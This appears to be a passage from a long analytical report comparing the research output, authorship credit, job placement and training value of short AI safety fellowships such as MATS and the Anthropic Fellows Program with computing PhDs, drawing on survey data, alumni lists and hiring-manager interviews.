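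Main conferences review papers more strictly than workshops do, but the evidence for the move from one to the other is only three papers. If those three are the 50%, the spring cohort wrote six, and one rejection would have reduced the share to a third. LASR also describes its papers as accepted to venues "including NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", which could mean workshops at all three conferences or only at ICML. The program's calls list its best results but don't give a main-conference acceptance rate across all cohorts.

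LASR produces one paper for each team of three or four people, about the same ratio as MATS's one paper for every three fellows. LASR teams write their papers in 13 weeks, whereas most MATS fellows now have at least six further months. But MATS's ratio includes recent fellows who haven't published yet, and paper counts don't measure how much work each paper took.

Anthropic said in its listing for applications due in January 2026 that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* ties that figure to the first cohort, which Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 people, so it may represent about a dozen papers or fewer. By autumn 2026, Anthropic said that over 65% of more than 200 fellows had published work from the fellowship. That is at least 130 people, which makes it much stronger evidence than the earlier figure despite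 the lower percentage. If the 200 include the fellows who began in July 2026 and would not finish until November, few of those fellows could have published anything yet. The wording also changed from "produced papers" to "published work", which is a broader category.

Smaller and part-time programs publish less detail. SPAR, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for projects of about three months, had more than 90 projects to present at its online event in December 2025. It said that ICML and NeurIPS had accepted projects from earlier rounds, but not how many. Apart runs weekend research sprints and an online fellowship of three to six months. It reported that in 2023, ten of its 24 fellows had finished their research and three papers were at machine learning workshops. Its sprints that year had more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects. Counting those projects as research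 output would put Apart's total for one year slightly above the 150 or so papers that MATS reported after four years.

### Who gets the credit for a paper

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the supervisor. Short programs pair fellows with established researchers, so most of their papers have both a lead author and a supervisor. A program can count such papers in several ways, and the choice can change the result by a factor of three. MATS's website lists the following four works as research by its fellows.

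*A Toy Model of Universality* is a study of how small neural networks learn mathematical operations. The fellow, Bilal Chughtai, is the first of its three authors, and the MATS mentor Neel Nanda is the last. *SolidGoldMagikarp*, by two fellows, is a forum post about strings of text that made a language model behave strangely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) built a website that forecasts AI progress, and the second and third of its four authors are MATS fellows. The fourth work is a test of whether AI agents could steal money from smart contracts, the programs that run automatically on a blockchain. MATS names only the first of its six authors as a fellow.

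| Work | Authors | Fellows named by MATS | Fellow as first author | Fellows' share of the authorship |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| *A Toy Model of Universality* | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1/3 |
| *SolidGoldMagikarp* | 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| AI forecasting website | 4 | 2 | No | 1/2 |
| Smart contract study | 6 | 1 | Yes | 1/6 |
| Total | | 6 | 3 | 2 |

MATS could accurately describe this output as six published fellows, four publications, three first-authored publications, or two publications if it split credit equally among each paper's authors. Of these measures, the number of published fellows most favors programs with large teams. Every LASR team sets out to release at least a preprint, so nearly all of its fellows will have a paper, however much each contributed. The number of first authors is better evidence about individuals, though it can miss a second author who did half the work.

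Anthropic now reports that 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. This figure doesn't measure how many were first or joint first authors, which was the program's original aim for every fellow.

Citations are also hard to credit to individual fellows. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 144 citations for *A Toy Model of Universality*. A count per fellow would give Chughtai all 144, while an equal three-way split would give him 48. Some of the citations may also be partly due to Nanda's existing reputation among people who study the inner workings of neural networks. Mentors often choose the research question, too, and a good question attracts citations however well the fellow does the work.

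When a mentor leads a paper, the alum's later work can be better evidence of what the alum can do. Johannes Treutlein, from the summer 2022 cohort, co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with his mentor, Evan Hubinger, who led the paper. Treutlein then published a follow-up at UAI 2023, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. The follow-up is the better evidence of his ability, although both papers count equally in a list of alumni papers.

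The dates of papers also need checking. MATS's account of its summer 2024 cohort mentions contributions to a paper on AI debate that won a best paper award at ICML 2024. ICML took submissions in the winter, months before the cohort began, so the summer program can't have produced the main work, though a fellow could have contributed to the paper. Anthropic lists what is almost certainly the same paper among the results of its own earlier collaborations with outside researchers.

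The dates on MATS's website don't help settle this. The page for the summer 2022 cohort dates both *SolidGoldMagikarp* and *A Toy Model of Universality* to spring 2026, about three years after they appeared. These may be the dates when someone added the papers to the site, and using them would greatly overstate how long fellows take to publish.

Some papers also come from more than one program. MATS describes the smart contract study as a joint project with the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic presents it as the work of its own fellows. Both descriptions are reasonable, but adding up the programs' totals would count the paper twice. About one fellow in nine goes on to another fellowship, so there are probably many such cases, and nobody has published a combined list of papers with the duplicates removed.

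### Work that paper counts miss

Some of the most useful work by alumni is software. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in cohort 5.0, wrote SAE Lens, a package for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. He also maintained TransformerLens, a widely used tool for studying language models. When MATS asked fellows in the 2024 extension about technical resources, those working on interpretability usually mentioned tools such as TransformerLens. Someone who maintains such a tool may save many other researchers time without getting a paper or a citation for it.

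After MATS, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi worked as a contractor for METR, evaluating GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, and then built an automated system for provoking bad behavior in models. An Anthropic fellow developed a method for blocking new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, using only a few examples of each. Anthropic calls the method a key component of the protections it introduced for its more capable models. Citations to a paper about the method would measure academic interest but not its use inside the company.

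Anthropic's publication rate includes some work of this kind, since its examples include Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. MATS's website is similarly broad and includes the forecasting website. Google Scholar is a poor measure of such output because people who read and discuss a forum post seldom cite it in papers. The forum post *SolidGoldMagikarp* has 18 citations on MATS's page, an eighth as many as *A Toy Model of Universality*. Google Scholar is also a poor measure of AI policy research read by government officials.

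Some work never becomes public. In August 2026, MATS opened a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers and told applicants that many of its strongest candidates had done their best work in confidence, without publishing it, or outside traditional research jobs. Work by alumni who join AI companies can also go unpublished. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows work or have worked at the company, and some of what they do will stay internal. A fellow who was hired after the program and spent two years on internal safeguards could count as a successful placement but have no publications.

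## What doctoral graduates publish, where they work, and how the two groups compare

The US government and the country's computing departments count new doctorates every year, so the evidence on how long a PhD takes and where graduates first work is much better than the evidence on short programs. But neither count has a category for AI safety, so the figures cover everyone who finishes a PhD in computing. For AI safety in particular, the evidence consists of lists that a few university groups publish of their own former students.

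### How long a doctorate takes, and how many people finish

The best source on duration is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, sends to everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. More than 90% respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report on the supply of computing PhDs. MATS heard from 46% of its alumni in 2024. For the 2,595 people who earned doctorates in computing subjects in 2024, NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* gives three median durations:

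| Years to the doctorate, counted from | All computer and information sciences | Computer science only |
|--|--|--|
| Start of the doctoral program | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Start of graduate school | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.3 | 8.0 |

Master's degrees probably explain much of the difference between the top two rows, since 73% of these graduates had one. NCSES counts a master's as part of the doctoral program only if the student earned it in the same field at the same university or needed it for admission. The longest figure also includes any years spent working between degrees. The graduates' median age was almost 31.

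The spring 2026 estimate for AI safety fellowships was 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing in the year. Short programs may therefore produce nearly as many people a year as American computer science doctoral programs, although few of the doctorates concern AI safety.

All these durations are for people who finished. *Where You Earn Your PhD Matters*, an article about academic hiring, cites five earlier studies for its estimate that 30% to 50% of doctoral students leave before graduating. The estimate isn't specific to computing, and two of the studies are more than 20 years old.

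Counts of students and degrees can't be used to calculate a better completion rate. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which surveys computing departments in the United States and Canada each year, reports that the 63 departments it follows over time awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025. Its growth figures imply that these departments enrolled only about 1,230 new doctoral students in 2020, and dividing the first number by the second gives a completion rate of 110%. Many of the 2025 graduates must have started before 2020, and the pandemic delayed some of them.

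### First jobs

CRA asks departments, not graduates, where each new PhD went. The degree figures in CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* cover the academic year 2024–25. For doctorates that US departments awarded, the results were:

| First job | Graduates | Share of known outcomes | Share of all graduates |
|--|--|--|--|
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% | 44.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Government | 44 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
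| Other or self-employed | 37 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Unknown | 578 | | 27.6% |

CRA's headline figure of 61.7% is the industry share among graduates whose outcomes are known. By the same method used for the MATS survey, the share among all graduates is between 45%, if none of the 578 with unknown outcomes went to companies, and 72%, if all of them did. Departments probably lose touch with graduates who join companies more often than with those who become professors, so 61.7% may be too low.

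The share of graduates who go into industry also varies a lot from year to year. Across the 63 departments, 63.1% of graduates with known jobs went into industry in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. A five-point gap between one year's doctoral graduates and one fellowship cohort would therefore mean very little.

The Survey of Earned Doctorates, which covers plans at graduation, gives a different number. The National Academies report that 2,037 computer and information science graduates described their plans in 2023. Of these, 62% had a definite job, 16% had a postdoctoral position (a temporary research post, usually at a university), and 22% had neither. Among those with a job, 69.5% were going to industry, which is 43% of the whole group. Depending on the source and the denominator, 43%, 62% and 70% are all accurate figures for the share of computing PhDs who go into industry. The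 National Academies also warn against reading much into the figures for 2021 to 2023, because many universities froze hiring during the pandemic while technology companies expanded.

AI Index (2021), an annual compilation from Stanford, used CRA data to show that the share of new North American AI PhDs going into industry rose from 44.4% in 2010 to 65.7% in 2019. The share entering academia fell from 42.1% to 23.7%, but the number entering it stayed roughly level while the number of graduates grew. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (2018) matched about 10,000 dissertations to LinkedIn profiles and found that most computing PhDs in earlier decades had also gone straight to companies.

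"Industry" in these counts covers both a researcher at an AI company and a software engineer at a bank, so a high industry share doesn't show how many doctoral graduates still do research.

First jobs are also a poor guide to later ones. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, linked the publications of about 150,000 computer science researchers to their online career profiles. Among those with PhDs, about 61% of 2005 graduates were in academia three years later, compared with about 47% of 2020 graduates. Over the same period, the share at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11%. Even the 47% is well above CRA's 32%, but the study covered a different group, since it included only people who had published at least one conference paper and drew them from all over the world.

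A short program wouldn't have been a real alternative for many of these graduates. According to NCSES, 58% of people who earned computing doctorates in the US in 2024 held temporary visas. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, studied 1,757 AI PhD graduates of leading American programs, over half of whom had earned their first degree abroad. They describe the PhD as a legal route into American jobs, because student visas have no annual cap and let graduates work for a limited period afterward. A 12-week fellowship is unlikely to offer a similar route.

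Fry and Glennon also found that internships during the PhD were a common way into top AI firms, especially for graduates from India, China and other lower- and middle-income Asian countries. Like the Anthropic Fellows Program, these internships serve as job trials, and firms can use them to judge candidates whose credentials they find hard to assess. Some of the apparent effect of a doctorate on graduates' jobs may therefore come from the internships.

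### What doctoral students publish

No dataset appears to report the median number of papers a machine learning PhD student publishes, the figure most needed for a comparison with MATS. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) reports that about 40% of doctoral students in the natural sciences and engineering publish during the degree. Students who finished had published more than those who left. The article also cites an older and much smaller study in which 24 of 54 graduate students had published something during the PhD, and a third of all graduates had published nothing over ten years.

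If only 40% of students publish, the median student has no papers, which is hard to believe of machine learning, where a thesis often consists of several papers and conferences publish new work within months. MATS's record lists a paper for 69% of the fellows in cohorts 5 to 8, but setting that against the 40% would mostly compare machine learning in 2026 with all of science and engineering more than 15 years earlier. Samples built from publication records, such as the one Miserocchi and her coauthors used, can't show what share of PhD students publish nothing, because they include only people with a paper.

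In the same data, each additional AI conference paper before graduation was associated with a half-percentage-point higher chance of joining one of the six large firms, an increase of about 7% relative to the average. This could be because able students both publish more and get better offers. To separate the effect of publishing from that of ability, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, a conference that makes all submissions and their review scores public, even for rejected papers. They studied about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, and reweighted the rejected authors to resemble the accepted ones in review scores, demographics and job history.

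An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. The method assumes that the two groups' careers would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Nobody can check this directly, but after reweighting, the researchers found no difference in trend before the conference. Publications and placements are therefore not independent signs of success, because publishing more helps a group place more of its members. The same probably holds for fellows.

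People who join the large firms go on to publish less. Five years after the move, their output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track university jobs, and their output of AI papers by about 46%. The number of their most highly cited AI papers rose, however, so a simple count exaggerates the loss. Some of the drop may also reflect extra papers they wrote before the move to impress recruiters. Comparing later paper counts between fellows and PhD graduates will therefore partly measure how many people in each group joined companies. Anthropic, which has hired more than a third of its past fellows, isn't one of the six firms, so its researchers may publish more or less than these figures suggest.

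Within a single group, too, publishing more papers does not always mean having more influence. *Impact and Productivity of PhD Graduates of Computer Science/Engineering Departments* (2017), a study of Greek universities, found no correlation between the number of articles and their impact, so many of the graduates with the longest publication lists ranked lower on influence.

### Doctorates in AI safety

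Nobody appears to have assembled a dataset of people who did a PhD on AI safety. Funders have paid for doctoral fellowships in the subject, but none seems to have published where its recipients went or what they wrote. University groups announce their graduates, but usually without identifying which ones worked on safety. BAIR (2026), the yearly showcase of Berkeley's main AI lab, lists AI safety alongside robotics, computer vision, health care and other research areas. To count the safety graduates, someone would have to read each thesis and judge whether it was about safety.

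The best substitute is a center devoted entirely to safety. The alumni section of *Our People*, the staff page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists 15 former PhD students and nearly all of their current jobs. For the 13 with both a start and an end year, the median stay was five years. Three of the 15 are professors, five work at large AI companies, five work at safety nonprofits, and two work at other companies.

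How many of them have a safety job depends on the definition:

| What counts as a safety job | People this adds | Running total |
|--|--|--|
| Researchers and leaders at safety nonprofits or on company safety teams | Gleave (FAR AI), Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Chan (METR), Shah (Google DeepMind), Toyer (OpenAI) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Other staff of safety nonprofits | Filan (MATS), Gates (FAR AI) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
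| Researchers elsewhere on related questions, such as safe robots or the social effects of algorithms | Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Fisac (Princeton), Sadigh (Stanford), Milli (Meta) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Anyone else at a company that builds advanced AI | Dennis (Google DeepMind), Watkins (OpenAI) | 13 of 15 (87%) |

The table's classifications are judgments, and a reader who knew these people's current projects would change some of them. Still, depending on the definition used, the same 15 careers give a placement rate anywhere from 33% to 87%, which is wider than the range of rates the short programs advertise. MATS's broad definition would include at least the top two rows. Even with matching definitions, comparing CHAI with MATS's 75% or 80% would be unfair to CHAI, because some of these people finished as long ago as 2017, when there were far fewer safety jobs.

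The list has other faults as a dataset. Its entry for Dylan Hadfield-Menell still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as a future event. It leaves out Johannes Treutlein, the MATS alumnus who began a PhD at CHAI. It also doesn't make clear whether everyone finished their PhD. Lawrence Chan's entry says he works at METR while still pursuing his PhD, and Daniel Filan's describes him as a student under a heading that gives his job at MATS.

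CHAI's announcements from 2020 and 2021 provide a small check on how quickly records of first jobs go out of date. CHAI (2020) reported positions at MIT, Princeton and DeepMind for three of the 15. CHAI (2021) reported postdocs at Cornell Tech and Stanford for Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Vael Gates and, in a later announcement, an engineering job at Cruise, a self-driving car company, for Thanard Kurutach. Four of the six are still listed with the same employer. Both postdocs have left academia, Gilbert for a company he runs and Gates for a safety nonprofit. A survey of first jobs would have recorded Gates as an academic and missed the move to a safety organization. It would also have recorded Jaime Fernandez Fisac in industry and missed his move to Princeton, because he worked at the self-driving company Waymo first.

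### Three clocks

Whether MATS fellows or PhD students publish more depends on the period measured, which could start when training began, start when it ended, or cover all the years a person has spent doing research.

The cleanest example is MATS's cohort 7. In May 2026, about 16 months after the cohort began, MATS recorded a median of two papers across all 73 fellows. The median was the same for the 27 who did only the main program and the 46 who continued into the extension phase. NCSES puts the length of a doctorate at 5.7 years, but no source gives the number of papers, so the table assumes four, spread evenly over the degree.

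| Clock | MATS fellow | Doctoral student or graduate | Who is ahead |
|--|--|--|--|
| 16 months after training began | 2 papers | 0.9 papers | Fellow |
| About a year after training ended | 2 papers | At least 4 papers | Doctoral graduate |
| Per year of research, if the fellow had none before MATS | 1.5 papers a year | 0.7 papers a year | Fellow |
| Per year of research, if the fellow had three years before MATS | 0.5 papers a year | 0.7 papers a year | Doctoral graduate |

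If a doctorate yields between three and eight papers, the fellow leads when papers are counted from the start of training and trails when they are counted from the end, so the result doesn't depend on the assumption of exactly four. Counting from the start, the doctoral student would need nine papers over the degree to be ahead at 16 months. Counting from the end, the PhD graduate is ahead with three. Doctoral students also tend to publish late, after courses and qualifying exams, so the estimate of 0.9 papers at 16 months is probably too high.

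Changing which papers count can reverse the result even if the period measured stays the same. MATS's analysis covers papers that appear after the program. Under the same rule, the doctoral graduate's thesis papers would not count, leaving about 0.7 papers from the year since graduation, and the fellow would be ahead again. The bottom row of the table has a similar weakness, because it includes the fellow's three earlier years of research but no papers from them. If the fellow had published 0.7 papers a year in that time, the total would be about four papers in 4.3 years, or 0.9 a year, which is more than the doctoral rate.

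Some comparisons measure time from a person's first publication because that date is easy to find. The Greek study avoided this method because it favors people who published nothing until the end of the PhD. A student who published a small workshop paper in the first year would look slower than one with the same thesis and no early paper.

The right way to account for time depends on the question. A new graduate choosing between the routes should count from the start of training, but over much longer than 16 months, and compare a new PhD with someone who did a short program and then worked for the rest of the 5.7 years. MATS's earliest fellows began in the winter of 2021–22 and will reach that point in the autumn of 2027, though MATS's published record by cohort starts only with cohort 5. An employer comparing two candidates who have just finished training will care about the papers each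 has, however long they took. A funder who wants the most research per year of support needs to compare rates of output, which requires knowing how much research each fellow had done before.

None of these ways of measuring time adjusts for who did the work. Doctoral students usually lead the main papers in their theses, but MATS's table doesn't show which fellows were first authors.

### Choices that favor one side

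Several other choices can tilt the comparison, and they don't all tilt it the same way.

Comparisons of the two groups usually leave out doctoral students who quit, because the figures cover only graduates, while MATS's publication table includes fellows who published nothing. If 40 of every 100 students left with one paper each, and the 60 who finished averaged four, the average would be 4.0 per graduate but 2.8 per person who started. For a prospective student, 2.8 is the better forecast. Leaving isn't always a failure. A student who quit to join a safety team would be missing from the doctoral figures but, if she had also done a short program, would be counted among its placements. No short program seems to publish how many fellows leave early, but a 12-week program probably loses far fewer people than a five-year degree.

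Some papers that look like results of MATS or a PhD come from earlier study. A MATS fellow who is partway through a doctorate may arrive with a half-finished thesis chapter and publish it a few months after the program. New PhD students may likewise publish work from a master's degree or a fellowship. Checking the affiliation and acknowledgments on each paper would catch many of these cases.

People who have done both a short program and a PhD, such as Treutlein, count in both groups. Moving them all into one group would change both averages, and neither choice is neutral. Reporting them separately would be the most informative way to judge whether a short program adds something to a PhD.

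The doctoral surveys have no category for safety jobs, and the short programs have no consistent category for research jobs. CRA's 61.7% in industry therefore can't be compared directly with MATS's 75% in alignment, transparency and security. A professor who studies alignment would count toward MATS's figure but not CRA's, and a PhD who designs databases for Amazon would count toward CRA's but not MATS's.

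### PhD holders and other fellows in the same program

Comparing fellows who have PhDs with other fellows in the same program would avoid many of these problems, since both groups would have the same mentors, deadlines and record-keeping. MATS has the data for this comparison. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, one of its unsigned selection analyses from 2026, uses education among other features to predict the scores that mentors give fellows. Each score combines the mentor's ratings of the fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its goals.

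The analysis reports R², the share of the variation in scores that all the features together explain, as 8% for 57 fellows in cohort 7, 34% for 67 in cohort 8 and 26% for 55 in cohort 9. According to the accompanying text, however, the features explain less than 25% in every cohort. The text may be using adjusted R², which corrects for the variation that a model with several features will appear to explain by chance when there are so few fellows. If the model had five features for cohort 7 and nine for the later cohorts, as the description suggests, adjusted R² would be roughly zero, 24% and 12%.

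MATS reports no separate result for education in its written conclusions, but it found that no feature, education included, was consistently a strong predictor in all three cohorts. It also coded education as a single scale from lower to higher degrees, and its published degree categories combine people who have a PhD with people still working on one. Even a clear result for education might therefore show only that people with more schooling did better or worse, not what finishing a doctorate adds.

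MATS's companion analysis of publications used education in the same way. Its model predicted with moderate accuracy which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, it would pick the one who published about 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are too high because MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to build it, and for cohort 6 the margin of error ran from 54% to 88%. In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's existing publication record. Many applicants with doctorates probably scored well on that, so a model that includes both may attribute some of the PhD's effect to the publication record.

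A simple table would be more useful than any of these models. It would show the median mentor score and the number of later papers for fellows who have a PhD, those still enrolled in one, and everyone else. MATS could produce it from records it already has.

### Cost

No fair comparison of cost is possible yet. Short programs publish stipends and some computing budgets, but not the full cost per fellow, including staff, offices, housing and mentors' time. NCSES reports that 85% of the computing PhDs of 2024 had received tuition remission, but not how much it was worth, and doctoral stipends vary by university. Any estimate of cost per paper would also be subject to every problem with counting papers. Whether a PhD looked cheap or expensive per year of training would depend on whether the teaching and research that students do for their universities counted as a benefit.

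## What employers hire on, and who goes on to lead research

AI safety employers say they trust a recommendation more than a degree or a publication list, provided it comes from someone they know who has worked with the candidate. MATS concluded this in the last quarter of 2025 from interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. This affects how to read placement rates, since short programs give their fellows this kind of recommendation.

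### The 23 interviews

John Teichman conducted all the interviews for MATS and wrote the report. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming for a mix of AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so the findings on governance jobs come from fewer people. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". The report rarely gives the number of interviewees, out of 23, who held a given view, so readers often can't tell whether a finding reflects most of them or only a few.

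MATS also has an interest in the answer, because it depends on donors and the report ends with a request for donations. A finding that employers rely on references from established researchers, and that fellowships are therefore crucial to hiring, helps MATS raise money. The choice of organizations may favor the same finding, because the employers MATS knows best probably include many whose staff have mentored for it. Findings that are awkward for MATS deserve more trust, such as interviewees' comments that three-month projects are often too short to judge a candidate and that they expect to need fewer junior people.

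The report updates an earlier one by yams, Jones and colleagues, who held 31 interviews for MATS in the winter and spring of 2024. When a reader asked how accurate the 2024 predictions had been, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression was that they were right in direction.

### Why references count for so much

Interviewees traced the problem to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even a well-funded organization can't simply hire more beginners. It looks instead for people who can work with little guidance. It also has to limit hiring mistakes, since a weak hire takes up time that a senior researcher could have spent on someone else. An employer can learn more from a trusted colleague who has watched a candidate work for months than from a few hours of interviews. A paper is ambiguous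 evidence because its readers can't see which author had the ideas.

Ordinary academic references carry much less weight. MATS quotes the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety team may therefore trust a fellow's reference after a few months of work more than a doctoral student's reference after five years with a supervisor. The difference depends on whether the team knows the person writing the reference, so it should disappear for a doctoral student whose supervisor is well known in AI safety.

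Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director, gave The Cognitive Revolution a similar explanation in January 2026. He said that once a team is growing fast, the main test of a new hire is whether the person justifies the extra management and could soon manage others. He described managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 direct reports. He also said that the field was growing by about 25% a year while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. If applications to MATS roughly track the number of job seekers, candidates per job are increasing by 12% to 36% a year, and employers can be choosier each year.

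References matter less for some jobs. AI companies separate safety research from building safeguards into products, where a change that reduces harmful output must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies tend to fill the product jobs from their own engineering staff, which leaves few openings for fellows. Some large organizations also told MATS that they had enough supervisors to grow but couldn't because of internal headcount limits.

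### What a reference does to a placement rate

A job that a fellow gets through a mentor's reference is evidence of both ability and access. Access alone could create a gap in placement rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 fellows with references and 100 outsiders without them apply for jobs, and 50 people in each group could do the work well. Employers recognize and hire 80% of the able fellows but only 30% of the able outsiders, and they hire nobody else. The placement rate would be 40% for fellows and 15% for outsiders, although the two groups were equally good.

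In this example, every fellow who gets a job deserves it, but the placement rate is misleading about the outsiders, because 35 able people among them have no job. A high placement rate can therefore be good evidence that a program's successful alumni are able, but poor evidence that they are better than people who never attended. Access still benefits the person who gains it, but it is worth less to the field if the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

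The advantage is probably largest where the training doubles as a job trial, as in Anthropic's program and doctoral students' company internships. A MATS fellow may have a mentor at one organization and apply to another, which then has to rely on the mentor's reference.

According to the interviewees, a mentor often can't tell from a three-month project whether a fellow is an independent researcher or does well only under close supervision, which limits the value of references from short programs. A mentor who suggested the question and met the fellow every week has seen how well the fellow carries out a plan, but may have seen little of how the fellow would choose one. MATS mentors can observe fellows for longer during the extension phase, so this criticism applies mainly to programs that end after about three months.

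Employers disagreed on the remedy. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce little research but let them screen four to five times as many people. Cutting 12 weeks to four would only triple the number, so the proposal must also assume less supervision per candidate or some other way to handle more people. Employers also wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Research taste is the ability to spot promising questions and decide which to pursue without constant guidance. MATS already collects mentor scores for its own use, so it could supply something like this.

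### Automation and junior work

Research taste has become more important to employers as AI systems have taken over more of the coding. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their working methods had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got more out of the AI tools because they could recognize and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it. The organizations expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to rise.

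Based on the 2024 interviews, MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments on an established line of research, connectors start new lines, and amplifiers manage people and projects. In the 2025 interviews, technical employers most wanted iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. In January 2026, Kidd instead thought amplifiers would probably be the most sought after within a year or two. He said hardly anyone hires connectors, because good connectors are already well known and often run their own organizations.

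Both forecasts imply that iterators will become less sought after. That makes past placement rates a weaker guide for new applicants, because most of the alumni they cover found work when employers mainly wanted people to carry out experiments. If AI tools do more of the coding and writing, publication counts also become weaker evidence of a researcher's skill, and employers may rely even more on references.

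### The argument for a doctorate

If employers will pay for judgment, it matters where people acquire it. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, March 2024) argues that a doctorate is usually the best place. The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who earned his PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit.

1. AI safety is short of research leads, who can generate new ideas, judge which are worth pursuing and teach others to do the same.
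2. This skill takes about five years to learn, and people learn it only by working on many projects and finding out which ideas succeed. Strong coding or mathematics speeds up the projects, but the person still has to learn from the results.
3. A good mentor shortens the process. Testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced researcher can often see at once whether it is promising and explain why.
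4. A doctorate provides such a mentor, other researchers to learn from, and three to five years of fairly secure funding with freedom to choose questions. That is enough time to try at least two ambitious ideas.
5. The alternatives lack one of these things. Independent researchers usually have no mentor. Engineers and junior researchers at companies or nonprofits mostly carry out other people's ideas.

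The third step matters most. Over five years, someone who tests one idea every six months gets ten results, while someone who brings a mentor a new idea each week, 48 weeks a year, gets 240 reactions. A mentor's reaction is only a prediction, so it isn't equivalent to a result, but there are so many more reactions that even fairly unreliable advice could help a great deal.

Gleave limits the claim to people who want to become research leads. He thinks that someone who wants to be an excellent engineer will learn faster on a good team than in a PhD, and that a job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. He also warns that a PhD doesn't teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, and that many students have poor mental health.

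The post compares the doctorate with independent research and junior research jobs, but not with short programs. One commenter pointed out that MATS had found many researchers willing to mentor newcomers every week. Another replied that the mentoring lasts only a few months, while good taste probably takes years to develop. A fellow who meets a mentor weekly for the main program and a six-month extension has about 38 meetings, compared with about 240 in a five-year doctorate. A few of the fellow's meetings may be more useful if the mentor works on AI safety and the doctoral supervisor doesn't. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from November 2024, notes that many people finish programs like MATS without a concrete plan, and recommends a doctorate over independent research for many of them.

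Kidd, who has an incentive to promote short programs, also said that staying in academia through a PhD is a strong option for many people. He said that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, though he gave no figures.

### Objections, and Gleave's answers

The most common objection to a doctorate is that a student may graduate too late to help if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives soon. Gleave agrees that a doctorate looks unattractive to anyone who expects such AI within five years. If it is ten years away, he wrote, a graduate would still have about five years to contribute.

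One commenter objected that people confuse "probably within ten years" with "in about ten years", and that a person who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within ten years should also allow for its arrival next year. Another answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every case, so a doctorate that made someone's research three times as good could be worth doing even if it took up half the available time.

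A simple model combines the two points. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year, safety research is useful only until then, and a doctorate takes five years. If there is a 50% chance of arrival within h years, a person who starts useful work after five years can expect to do 2^(−5/h) times as much of it as one who starts now. To make up for the delay, the doctorate must make the person's later research 2^(5/h) times as valuable as it would be without one. The required increase is smaller if the research done during the PhD is useful.

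| Years until an even chance of arrival (h) | Improvement needed if research during the PhD is worth nothing | Improvement needed if it is worth half as much as the alternative |
|--|--|--|
| 10 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 7 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 5.7 times | 3.3 times |

In January 2026, Kidd gave 2033 as a reasonable middle estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which matches the seven-year row. On that estimate, a doctorate needs to improve later research by about 60% at most. For someone who expects an even chance of arrival within two or three years, the improvement would have to be far larger. Nobody has measured the improvement, and the suggested factor of three was a guess. The model also assumes that a student's work keeps its value until artificial general intelligence arrives, so it would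 overstate the value of a doctorate if AI systems took over research on promising questions some years earlier.

The argument about timelines doesn't settle whether any one person should do a PhD. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that personal fit matters more for a PhD than for most career paths, and that it is a mistake to start one without first finding out whether a job in the field is already attainable.

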